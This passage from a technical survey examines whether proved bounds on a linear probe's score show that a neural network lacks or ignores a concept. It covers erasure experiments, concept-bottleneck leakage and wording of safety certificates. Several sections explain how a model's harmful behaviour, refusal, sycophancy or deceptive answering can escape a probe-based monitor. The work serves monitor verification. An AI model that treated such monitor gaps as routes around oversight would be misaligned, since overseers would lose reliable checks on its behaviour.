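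There is more reason for concern in an unedited network, because all its layers train together. If an early layer encodes a concept nonlinearly, later layers can learn to decode it, and training could even encourage this. *LEACE* suggests applying concept scrubbing during training, but leaves open whether the network would then learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear way. If it did, a linear probe would find nothing at any scrubbed layer, even if the layers in between were using the concept.

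## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A concept can also be absent in the sense that the model doesn't use it, meaning it plays no part in what the model does. An operator worried about harmful behaviour may care more about non-use than about whether anyone can read the concept from an activation. A bound on a probe's score is weak evidence of non-use, because the model's later layers may depend on directions other than the one the probe reads.

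### How behaviour can escape the bound

Suppose a model produces a harmful output when v·h is high, where v is a fixed direction that its later layers read. Let the probe's weight vector w have length 1. Then v splits into a part along w and a part u perpendicular to it, v = αw + u, and

v·h = α(w·h) + u·h.

A proved bound limits only w·h. If α is zero, the later layers don't use the probe's direction, so the bound places no limit on the harmful output. If α is negative, an upper limit on the probe's score puts a lower limit on the first term, but safety requires an upper limit. Even if v and w point in the same direction, the probe's threshold may differ from the score at which the later layers produce the harmful output. For example, a proof might show that every score is below 0 when the later layers produce the harmful output at any score above −2.

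*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a layer that writes a concept twice, as h = (y, y). A probe can read the first number while the later layers read the second. On ordinary inputs the two numbers agree, so the probe predicts the model's behaviour perfectly. But if some unusual inputs produce (0, 1), a verifier can prove that the first number stays at 0 throughout a region of such inputs, even though the model acts on the concept for every input in it.

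### Information that the task did not need

Networks often encode information that doesn't help with the task they were trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the task, they used only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 in all, so that tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict tense from the sentence representations. For one type of network, this probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, and chance was 50%. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

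Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task. In an artificial task, the networks only had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could still detect the letter with accuracy well above chance.

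This shows that high probe accuracy is poor evidence that a network uses what the probe reads. It does not quite show that these networks made no use of tense, because nobody tested whether changing the tense would change their answers.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing it from BERT's activations and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They applied INLP to the last layer until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common label, then passed the edited activations to the word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

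| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
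| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to establish much.

The result for phrase boundaries is also narrower than it looks. When the word BERT had to predict was hidden, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Removal did the most damage around the middle layers, so the information about phrase boundaries in the last layer may be left over from earlier processing.

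The large drops in the table are hard to interpret, because INLP produced some of them by deleting most of the activation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of the rest. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each removal, with the random control in brackets.

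| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In two of the three cases, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so those INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection and LEACE caused smaller losses, but their random controls caused almost none. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to BERT and retrained its output layer. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose to about 97%, which suggests that little besides the property was missing. After INLP, it reached only 87% for grammatical relations. BERT therefore uses these properties, though much less than the original figures suggested. The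 re-run left out phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

The choice of erasure method can change where a model appears to use a concept. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11. INLP had deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17.

Concept scrubbing, the layer-by-layer procedure from the previous section, keeps later layers from restoring a concept in linearly readable form. *LEACE* tested the procedure on seven language models and measured their loss at predicting text, in bits per byte. In LLaMA-7B, removing part-of-speech information raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, removing part-of-speech information raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, while removing random directions raised it to 0.63. An older erasure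 method that makes larger edits raised the loss to 3.24 in LLaMA-7B and 4.69 in Pythia-12B.

This is strong evidence that language models rely on linearly readable grammar, but the size of the effect is less certain. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token has a loss of 2.66 on the Pythia text. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models had a higher loss, so the edits probably disrupted more than grammar.

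### When safety-related directions have little effect

Similar gaps appear for concepts closer to safety. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines directions associated with a model giving up its answer. In Qwen-1.5B, a probe's score of 0.632 was statistically significant, but deleting its direction did not change the model's behaviour. Deleting a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect, while deleting one that scored 0.778 reduced the model's changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Higher-scoring probes may therefore be more likely to find directions that affect behaviour, but three models are too few to establish a cut-off.

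A probe can work well and still fail such a test. In a 2026 check on directions for refusal and sycophancy, subtracting larger and larger multiples of a direction steadily reduced the behaviour in every case. Deleting the direction, which tests whether the model needs it, gave mixed results:

| Model and behaviour | Deleting the difference between class means | Deleting the logistic-regression direction |
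|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | less refusal | less refusal |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 3 points more refusal | less refusal |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | less sycophancy | no effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | no reduction | no reduction at three of four checkpoints |

The proposed explanation is that the difference between class means combines the direction the model uses with correlates such as length or formality. For Gemma-2, removing the strongest variation within each class before computing the difference changed the effect from a 3-point increase in refusal to a 17-point decrease. For Mistral-7B, the corrected direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the original, so the original consisted almost entirely of correlates. The original direction also had an AUROC of 0.49, so it was no better than chance as a detector.

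Subtracting a direction can change a model's behaviour even when deleting it does not, as the earlier example of harmful prompts with violent words shows. The first number marks harm and the second a violent word, and the difference between the class means was (1, 3). Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is at least 0.5. A harmful prompt without a violent word has activation (1, 0). Subtracting (1, 3) gives (0, −3), and the model stops refusing. Deleting the component along (1, 3) gives (0.9, −0.3), and the model still refuses. A large enough push along a mostly irrelevant direction can therefore change behaviour through the small part of the direction that matters.

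A probe's direction can affect a model's output and still respond to many things the model ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for true statements in Gemma-2-9B when the model was told to answer deceptively. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped only 6.8%, while deleting 16 that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output flipped 12.1%. Deleting random features flipped 0.7%. The features most aligned with the probe moved its score about three times as much as the influential ones did, but had about half the effect on the answers. These figures come from one layer of one model.

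Failed steering is weaker evidence than failed deletion that a model doesn't use a concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in all three models tested, the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for steering it. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between class means. This fits the earlier distinction between the best direction for reading a concept and the direction in which the concept moves activations. Steering along a probe's weights can therefore fail even when the model uses the concept.

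Several negative results are hard to interpret because the models may have ignored the information, or may have used it through directions that the researchers didn't try. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activations revealed whether its answer would be correct before it answered. Seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights and three trained adapters, produced no consistent change in how often the model succeeded. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly readable in four models, but the directions it identified often had only weak control over Qwen3 14B's word predictions.

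A model may also use only part of what a probe reads. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight language models yes-or-no questions about fictional worlds where the evidence contradicted common sense, for example one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

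Ding and Zhang tested whether Qwen2.5-7B used this information by comparing its predictions for pairs of prompts that swapped cause and effect. Deleting a direction computed from such pairs removed 96% of the difference between the two sets of predictions, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. The model evidently used the computed direction for something, but moving activations along it changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the entire activation with one from a matched question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, so the information that controlled the answer was present at that layer, but mostly in other directions.

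### How removal experiments can mislead

A removal experiment can overstate how much a model uses a concept if it damages other information, as INLP did in BERT, or understate it if it leaves the concept in place. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. Deleting one probe direction often did little harm, but a new probe trained at the same layer after the deletion was as accurate as the old one. The deletion had not removed the concept, so the experiment could not show whether the network needed it.

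Jiang then deleted directions with INLP and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The table shows what share of their above-chance accuracy networks lost on the task about ones and on a second task, tracking rearrangements of three objects.

| Edit | Loss in above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|
| One probe direction | 0% to 4.9% |
| INLP, nine of ten combinations of task and network | 78% to 98% |
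| Equally many random directions | 0% to 3.9% |

Directions that had looked irrelevant one at a time were essential together. The remaining combination lost 46% on average. In one of its four training runs, a new linear probe was at chance after INLP had deleted 23 directions, but the network solved the task as well as before. It was presumably still using information about the concept that no linear probe could read.

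Later layers can also restore information that an experimenter has removed. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to delete broad part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. INLP removes only what linear probes can read, so the later layers may have rebuilt the part-of-speech information from what remained.

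A related problem, known as self-repair, arises when researchers delete a component and other components seem to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many models and described it as noisy and imperfect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. In four language models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Many later neurons opposed that signal during normal operation, and deleting it released their opposition. Ahmad and colleagues describe a later neuron's contribution as

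E(λ) = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 when the original signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constant a is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a neuron that opposes it. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested, 68 responded clearly to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

Suppose the original signal adds 10 to the verdict and a later neuron subtracts 4 in response. Deleting the signal removes both effects, so the verdict falls by 6, which seems to understate the signal's contribution of 10. If the neuron subtracted 10 instead, deleting the signal would not change the verdict, even though later layers read the signal. That cancellation might not hold on other inputs. In the real models, the response stayed proportional to the signal only until the signal was fully reversed, then levelled off.

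*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by how fully they change a target property and how well they preserve another one. The methods were tested on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. On scales from 0 to 1, INLP scored 0.33 for changing the subject's grammatical number and 0.78 for preserving that of a nearby noun. A method that uses the same classifiers to push activations towards the opposite grammatical number scored 1.00 and 0.72, and it made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time. The paper concludes that replacing a property with its opposite is more reliable than removing it.

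INLP's low score may be partly due to the test itself. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the probes used to evaluate the edits had not been trained on activations without grammatical number, since every English sentence has a subject with number. They also did not test mean projection or LEACE, which passed the controls in the later BERT experiment. Removing a concept can therefore give useful evidence if the experimenter checks that the concept is gone and that random edits of the same size do less harm. The remaining weakness is that these methods leave nonlinear information behind.

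Canby and colleagues also answer an earlier criticism from Kumar and colleagues, who showed that removing a concept can destroy other features. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on the edited activations, whereas the question here is what an existing model does with its activations without further training.

### When a correlation is enough

A monitor can be useful even if the model doesn't use the direction the monitor reads. If high scores reliably accompany dangerous inputs, an operator can use the scores to stop those inputs. A monitor may even be most useful when the model represents that an input is dangerous but doesn't act on that information.

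Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 45% of the hazards, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The best steering method made the model flag 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Passing the probe's alarms to a clinician would avoid the need to steer the model.

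The probe's AUROC may overstate how well it detects hazards. Half of the messages were written by doctors and half by real patients, and 66% of the doctors' messages described hazards, compared with 6% of the patients'. A classifier that could only tell which half a message came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The correlation between source and hazard could disappear in a clinic where every message is real, so a monitor needs testing on messages like those it will receive.

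A guarantee about behaviour needs more than a strong correlation. Suppose the probe's score and the quantity t that drives a harmful output both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.95, and the model misbehaves whenever t is above 0. Only about 0.1% of inputs that score −1 lead to misbehaviour, which is excellent for a monitor. But a proof that every score in a region stays below −1 still allows misbehaviour on some inputs in that region. Like a low miss rate, the 0.1% doesn't usefully limit how often the model misbehaves within a small region.

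Ding and Zhang's questions show how far a model's behaviour can diverge from a probe's output. Suppose a verifier proved that a probe's score stays on the "no" side for every question in a list like theirs. Those scores would probably match what the evidence supports, but the model could still answer "yes" to half of the questions.

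## What would have to be proved for absence to follow?

In Ding and Zhang's experiment, the models often gave the wrong answer even though the probes read the right one. A verifier could avoid this mismatch by bounding the model's preference for "yes" over "no" instead of the probe's output. Other proofs can also establish some form of absence, but each either requires more than a bound on a probe or supports a narrower conclusion.

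### Concepts that a score defines

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If the model always chooses the token with the highest logit, it can't choose "yes" where "no" has a higher one. Proving that "no" has a higher logit than "yes" throughout a region is therefore enough to show that the behaviour "the next token is 'yes'" is absent there. The logits define this concept, so the proof needs no labels or completeness premise.

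Many systems choose tokens at random instead, with probabilities that come from the softmax of the logits. If "no" leads by at least m throughout the region, then

P("yes") ≤ 1/(1 + e^m),

so a proved lead of 5 keeps the probability of "yes" below 0.7%. A limit on the logit of "yes" alone would not help. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so even a very low logit can be the highest one.

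The resulting claim is narrow. The model could still agree by writing "Indeed", or begin with "no" and reverse itself later in the sentence. Excluding agreement in general would require a list of every way to agree. Someone could also make a harm probe complete by defining "harmful" as "scoring at least 0 on the probe". But an operator would then have to ask whether this definition matches the harm they worry about, which is the same completeness question.

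### Networks that pass on only the score

A bound on a probe's score proves that later layers don't use the concept if all they receive is a 1 when the score s reaches a threshold t and a 0 otherwise. If the score stays below t throughout a region, the later layers receive 0 for every input in it and compute the same output, so they can't use the concept or anything else about the input. The same is true if they receive only ReLU(s − t), the amount by which the score exceeds t, because that is also zero throughout the region. The concept may still be present in the input, since the probe can miss it.

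Because a single yes-or-no signal is rarely enough for a network to be useful, concept bottleneck models compute a score for each of many concepts, such as "black wings" or "striped", and base the final answer on those scores. Later layers may therefore be able to infer a concept from the other scores even when its own score is bounded. For example, the score for "asks for a weapon" could be 0 while the scores for "mentions explosives" and "asks for instructions" are both 1, and later layers could combine those two to infer that the request is for a weapon.

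A bottleneck is hard if it rounds each score to 0 or 1, and soft if it passes on the score itself or a probability computed from it. In a soft bottleneck, a score can carry information while staying below its threshold, as s′ did in the two-input network. If that information goes beyond what the concept's true labels contain, researchers call it leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that were absent from every input. They trained a network to give the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a 4 and that it was a 5, using only images of other digits. A second network then predicted from those two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The true labels were always "not 4" and "not 5", so they could support only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. The first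 network had finished training before the second began, so the odd-or-even task had not shaped the probabilities. They varied with each image's distance from the boundary for "4" or "5", which was related to the digit shown.

Leakage can be worse when the two parts train together. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the model had to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but its bottleneck had scores for only two of them. The true yes-or-no labels for those two allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, because a randomly chosen positive case and negative case have the same number of positive labels a quarter of the time. The soft bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third number.

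*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy might have a score for how aggressive the tumour looks, but none for whether the cancer has spread. Training could then leak information about spread into the tumour score. A proof that this score stays below its threshold would not stop the model from using that information. The paper also traces leakage to weak training on the concept labels, overly flexible representations of each concept, and a final stage that is poorly suited to the task.

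They measure leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept ĉ and its true label c reveal about the task's answer y. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use the same measure,

max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y)),

averaged over concepts. They found almost no leakage in hard bottlenecks and more in soft ones. The table shows the accuracy of three hard models, three soft models and an ordinary network without a bottleneck.

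| Dataset | Hard | Soft | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On the bird images, a hard bottleneck hardly lowers accuracy. But PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true labels of all 40 reaches only about 12% accuracy. The soft models did about six times as well, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the labels do not contain. The leakage measure could miss some of this information, because it is calculated for one concept at a time and many scores together can contain more information than any single score.

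Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images so that they contain no information about the image or the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained several models this way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a model with continuous scores leaked strongly. An earlier comparison, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), used artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer. Networks with soft scores averaged 86% accuracy, and those with hard scores averaged 50%.

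Even with hard scores, proving that later layers don't use a concept may require bounds on many scores at once, because k hard scores let those layers distinguish up to 2^k cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about images of digits.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is often necessary for accuracy. The paper proposes training models to remain accurate when a person corrects their concept scores, even if the scores also carry other information. This is a reasonable goal for a model that people will correct, but meeting it would not prove that the model doesn't use a particular concept, because the other information could include that concept.

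### A bottleneck in a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built concept scores into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the model computes its logits, it splits the final activation h into three parts,

h = k̂ + û + ε,

where k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, û is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed ones, and ε is whatever remains. Each logit is a linear function of h, so it is exactly the sum of a contribution from each part.

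This makes a bound on a concept's score more informative than usual. Suppose a verifier proves that the weight of one named concept never exceeds 0.01 in a region. If that concept would add 5 to a token's logit at full weight, it adds at most 0.05 in that region, so the proof shows that this one term in the sum is small.

It does not establish non-use, because the three parts always add up to h, so the other two parts supply whatever the named concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues discourage this by randomly dropping ε during training and penalising covariance between k̂ and û. But two quantities can have zero covariance and still be related, as the four-point example showed.

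Removing ε altogether in a much smaller model reduced accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, so the researchers kept ε. Even without ε, the model would not have had a strict bottleneck, because the unnamed concepts could still carry information about the named ones.

### Activations that barely differ

Instead of restricting what the later layers receive, a proof could show that the whole activation hardly changes. Suppose any two activations from the region are at most δ apart. A decoder f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes faster than L times the distance its input moves, so

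|f(h) − f(h′)| ≤ L·|h − h′| ≤ Lδ

for any two activations h and h′ from the region. For a linear probe, L is the length of w. But the inequality also covers nonlinear decoders, and it limits movement in every direction.

This gives a form of unreadability by limiting how much a decoder can improve on a constant guess. If the decoder's output is the log-odds that the concept is present, a constant guess at the middle of its range differs from that output by at most Lδ/2. Log loss in nats changes no faster than the log-odds, so the decoder's average loss is at most Lδ/2 below that of the constant guess. The V-information is therefore at most about 0.72·Lδ bits, whatever the distribution of inputs within the region. If Lδ is 0.1, no decoder with this Lipschitz constant gains more than about 0.07 bits.

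The same proof limits how much the model can use differences between inputs in the region. If the later layers have Lipschitz constant L, their output varies by at most Lδ over the region. A model that behaves dangerously everywhere in the region can also satisfy this bound, so someone still has to check the output for at least one input there.

Proving that the concept is absent from the input requires the extra premise that activations of inputs with the concept are always more than δ away from activations of inputs without it. The region then can't contain activations from both kinds of input, so if one input with an activation in the region is known to lack the concept, all the others do too.

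For example, in the two-input network, let x1 lie between 0.5 and 0.55, and x2 between −0.25 and −0.2. The activations h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 each vary by at most 0.1, so no two activation vectors are more than √0.02, or about 0.14, apart. The concept is again "x2 is positive", but we now consider only inputs where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at least 0.1 away from zero. For these inputs, h1 − h2 is at least 0.2 when the concept is present and at most −0.2 when it is absent, so activation vectors with opposite labels are at least 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, apart. Inputs in the original ranges produce activation vectors closer together than that, so they must all have the same label as (0.5, −0.2), which lacks the concept.

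This worked because the concept is a formula. For real concepts, testers can only look for pairs of inputs with opposite labels and similar activations. More data can lower the estimate of the smallest distance but never raise it, as with a probe's lowest score. The altered digits from Tramèr and colleagues are a warning, because their labels changed while the classifier's output stayed the same.

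The proof is also difficult because a verifier must bound every coordinate of the activation, and small uncertainties add up. If each of 4,096 coordinates varies by at most 0.01, two activations can still be 0.64 apart in Euclidean distance. L also has no upper limit in principle. Most decoders would produce nearly the same output for two activations that differ by 0.001, but a decoder that multiplies the difference by 10,000 can separate them easily.

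### When a low score implies a safe output

An operator who cares mainly about behaviour could ask for a proof that connects the probe's score to the network's output. In the two-input network, suppose the output is y = h1 − h2 and any value above 1 is unsafe. The original bound on the score, s ≤ −0.5, means that h1 + h2 is at most 2. This does not make the network safe, because the input (1, 1) produces the activation (2, 0), which satisfies the bound and gives y = 2.

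A tighter bound does. If h1 + h2 is at most 1, so that s is at most −1.5, then

y = h1 − h2 ≤ h1 + h2 ≤ 1,

because a ReLU never makes h2 negative. The tighter bound holds when x1 is between −1 and 0.5 and x2 is between −0.5 and 0.5. It is not a reason to think that x2 is negative. For example, (0.5, 0.5) has the concept and scores −1.5. But its output is exactly 1, which is safe.

This argument does not require completeness, because every input with a low enough score is safe, including inputs where the probe misses the concept. Cheng and colleagues needed completeness because their proof covered only the images their characterizer accepted, whereas a proof about low scores covers the images a probe rejects.

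For this small box, interval bounds could prove y ≤ 1 directly, since h1 is at most 1 and h2 is at least 0. The implication is more useful in a live monitor because it holds for every activation with no negative entries. Whenever the monitor computes a score of at most −1.5, the output must be safe, and nobody has to define a region of inputs or verify the layers below the probe.

In a larger network, the proof has to cover directions that the probe does not measure. Suppose the output is v·h and the only known fact is that w·h is at most c. Then the output has an upper limit only if v = λw for some λ ≥ 0. Otherwise, h can move in a direction that increases the output without limit while w·h stays at most c.

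If h has no negative entries, a weaker condition is enough. The condition is that, for some λ ≥ 0, each entry of v is at most λ times the corresponding entry of w. Then v·h ≤ λ(w·h) ≤ λc. In the example, v = (1, −1), w = (1, 1) and λ = 1, so the limit on y is 1 when c = 1 and 2 when c = 2.

A transformer's residual stream can have negative entries, so this method would not apply to it without other limits, such as a lower and upper bound on each activation. Later layers also use activations from other tokens, so a low score at one token would not limit the output unless the proof covered those activations too.

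### Rules that connect concepts and outputs

Working with vision-language models, Mangal and colleagues verified rules similar to this implication. One rule was that if an image classifier predicts "truck", its activation must match "wheels" more strongly than "ears". Equivalently, if the match with "wheels" is no stronger than the match with "ears", the classifier does not predict "truck".

They took the directions for wheels and ears from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and mapped the classifier's activations to CLIP's by fitting a linear function with a constant term. The classifier had only one linear layer after these activations, so each rule became a linear program that a solver could check in seconds. They tested the rules over boxes around activations from real images. They thought it was too strong to require a rule to hold for every possible input, because most are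 not meaningful images.

Even a completed proof would depend on the map from the classifier to CLIP. In one case, CLIP correctly labelled an image "plane", but labelled the classifier's mapped activation for the same image "ship".

Dankworth and Schwalbe propose rules that use probes directly, such as "if the sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". They attach the probes to hidden layers as extra outputs and search for small changes to an image that break the rule. The search could find an image that the network still calls a stop sign even though its octagon probe no longer responds. Either the network or the probe could be at fault. Failing to find such an image would not prove that the rule always holds. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally.

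### Patterns of active units

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, used many conditions on the activations instead of one score. For each digit, they recorded which ReLU units were nearly always on and which were nearly always off in the training images. The resulting pattern requires those units to be in their recorded states and ignores the rest. Each unit's state depends on whether a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations is positive, so a pattern resembles a large set of linear probes whose yes-or-no outputs are known.

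One proof, for a network with four layers of 256 units, shows that every possible image matching the pattern for "1" gets the label "1". It covers images far from any training example, whereas most robustness proofs cover only a small ball around one image. The size of the region it covers depends on how consistently a unit must behave before the pattern includes it.

| Required consistency | Test images of 1 that match (of 1,135) | Other digits that match |
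|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

Lowering the required consistency adds units to the pattern, which makes it harder to match. The proof succeeded at 99%, where the pattern covers 84% of the test images of "1". Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can match the patterns of two different digits at 99%. At 100%, they could construct images that matched any pair of patterns.

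Geng and colleagues suggest that the verified pattern can serve, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. Under this definition, the network's own activations determine what counts as a "1", and the concept has the same limits as one defined by a logit. The pattern misses 16% of the test images of "1", so failing to match it does not show that an image contains no 1. A match guarantees the network's label, but the person who labelled the image may disagree. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that they say matches the verified pattern for "1", although their own count at 99% includes no such image. They attribute cases like this to noisy labels.

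### Wording a certificate

The link between a word and a set of inputs can also fail before verification starts. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts requests such as checking whether a bird is still classified correctly when its beak is hidden. A language model identifies the object and the change, a detector finds the beak, and the system writes a query about those pixels for an ordinary verifier. The language models identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of bird requests. The best detector setting found the right part only 55% of the time, and at least one of the four settings found it 83% of the time.

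If the detector marks a wing instead, the verifier may prove something true about hiding the wing. Elboher and colleagues therefore ask the user to approve the marked area, and their system returns "unknown" if the user does not. A certificate for a probe should make its link to the concept equally easy to inspect. For a probe that detects harmful requests, an accurate one might read:

In exact arithmetic, this probe's score at layer 16 and the last token of the prompt is below 0 for every prompt in region R. If every prompt that is harmful under our guidelines scores at least 0, then R contains no harmful prompts. We assume this condition but have not proved it. The probe missed none of 300 harmful prompts drawn at random from last month's traffic, so its miss rate on that traffic is below 1% with 95% confidence. The miss rate within R could be higher.

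The certificate should also identify the exact versions of the model, the probe and the guidelines, since it may not apply if any of them changes. A claim about the deployed system would also need a proven bound on rounding error.

For the two-input network, a certificate about the output can be shorter because it does not depend on the concept:

In exact arithmetic, the score s is at most −1.5 for every input with x1 between −1 and 0.5 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Every activation with no negative entries and a score of at most −1.5 gives an output y of at most 1. The output is therefore safe for all these inputs, whether or not x2 is positive.
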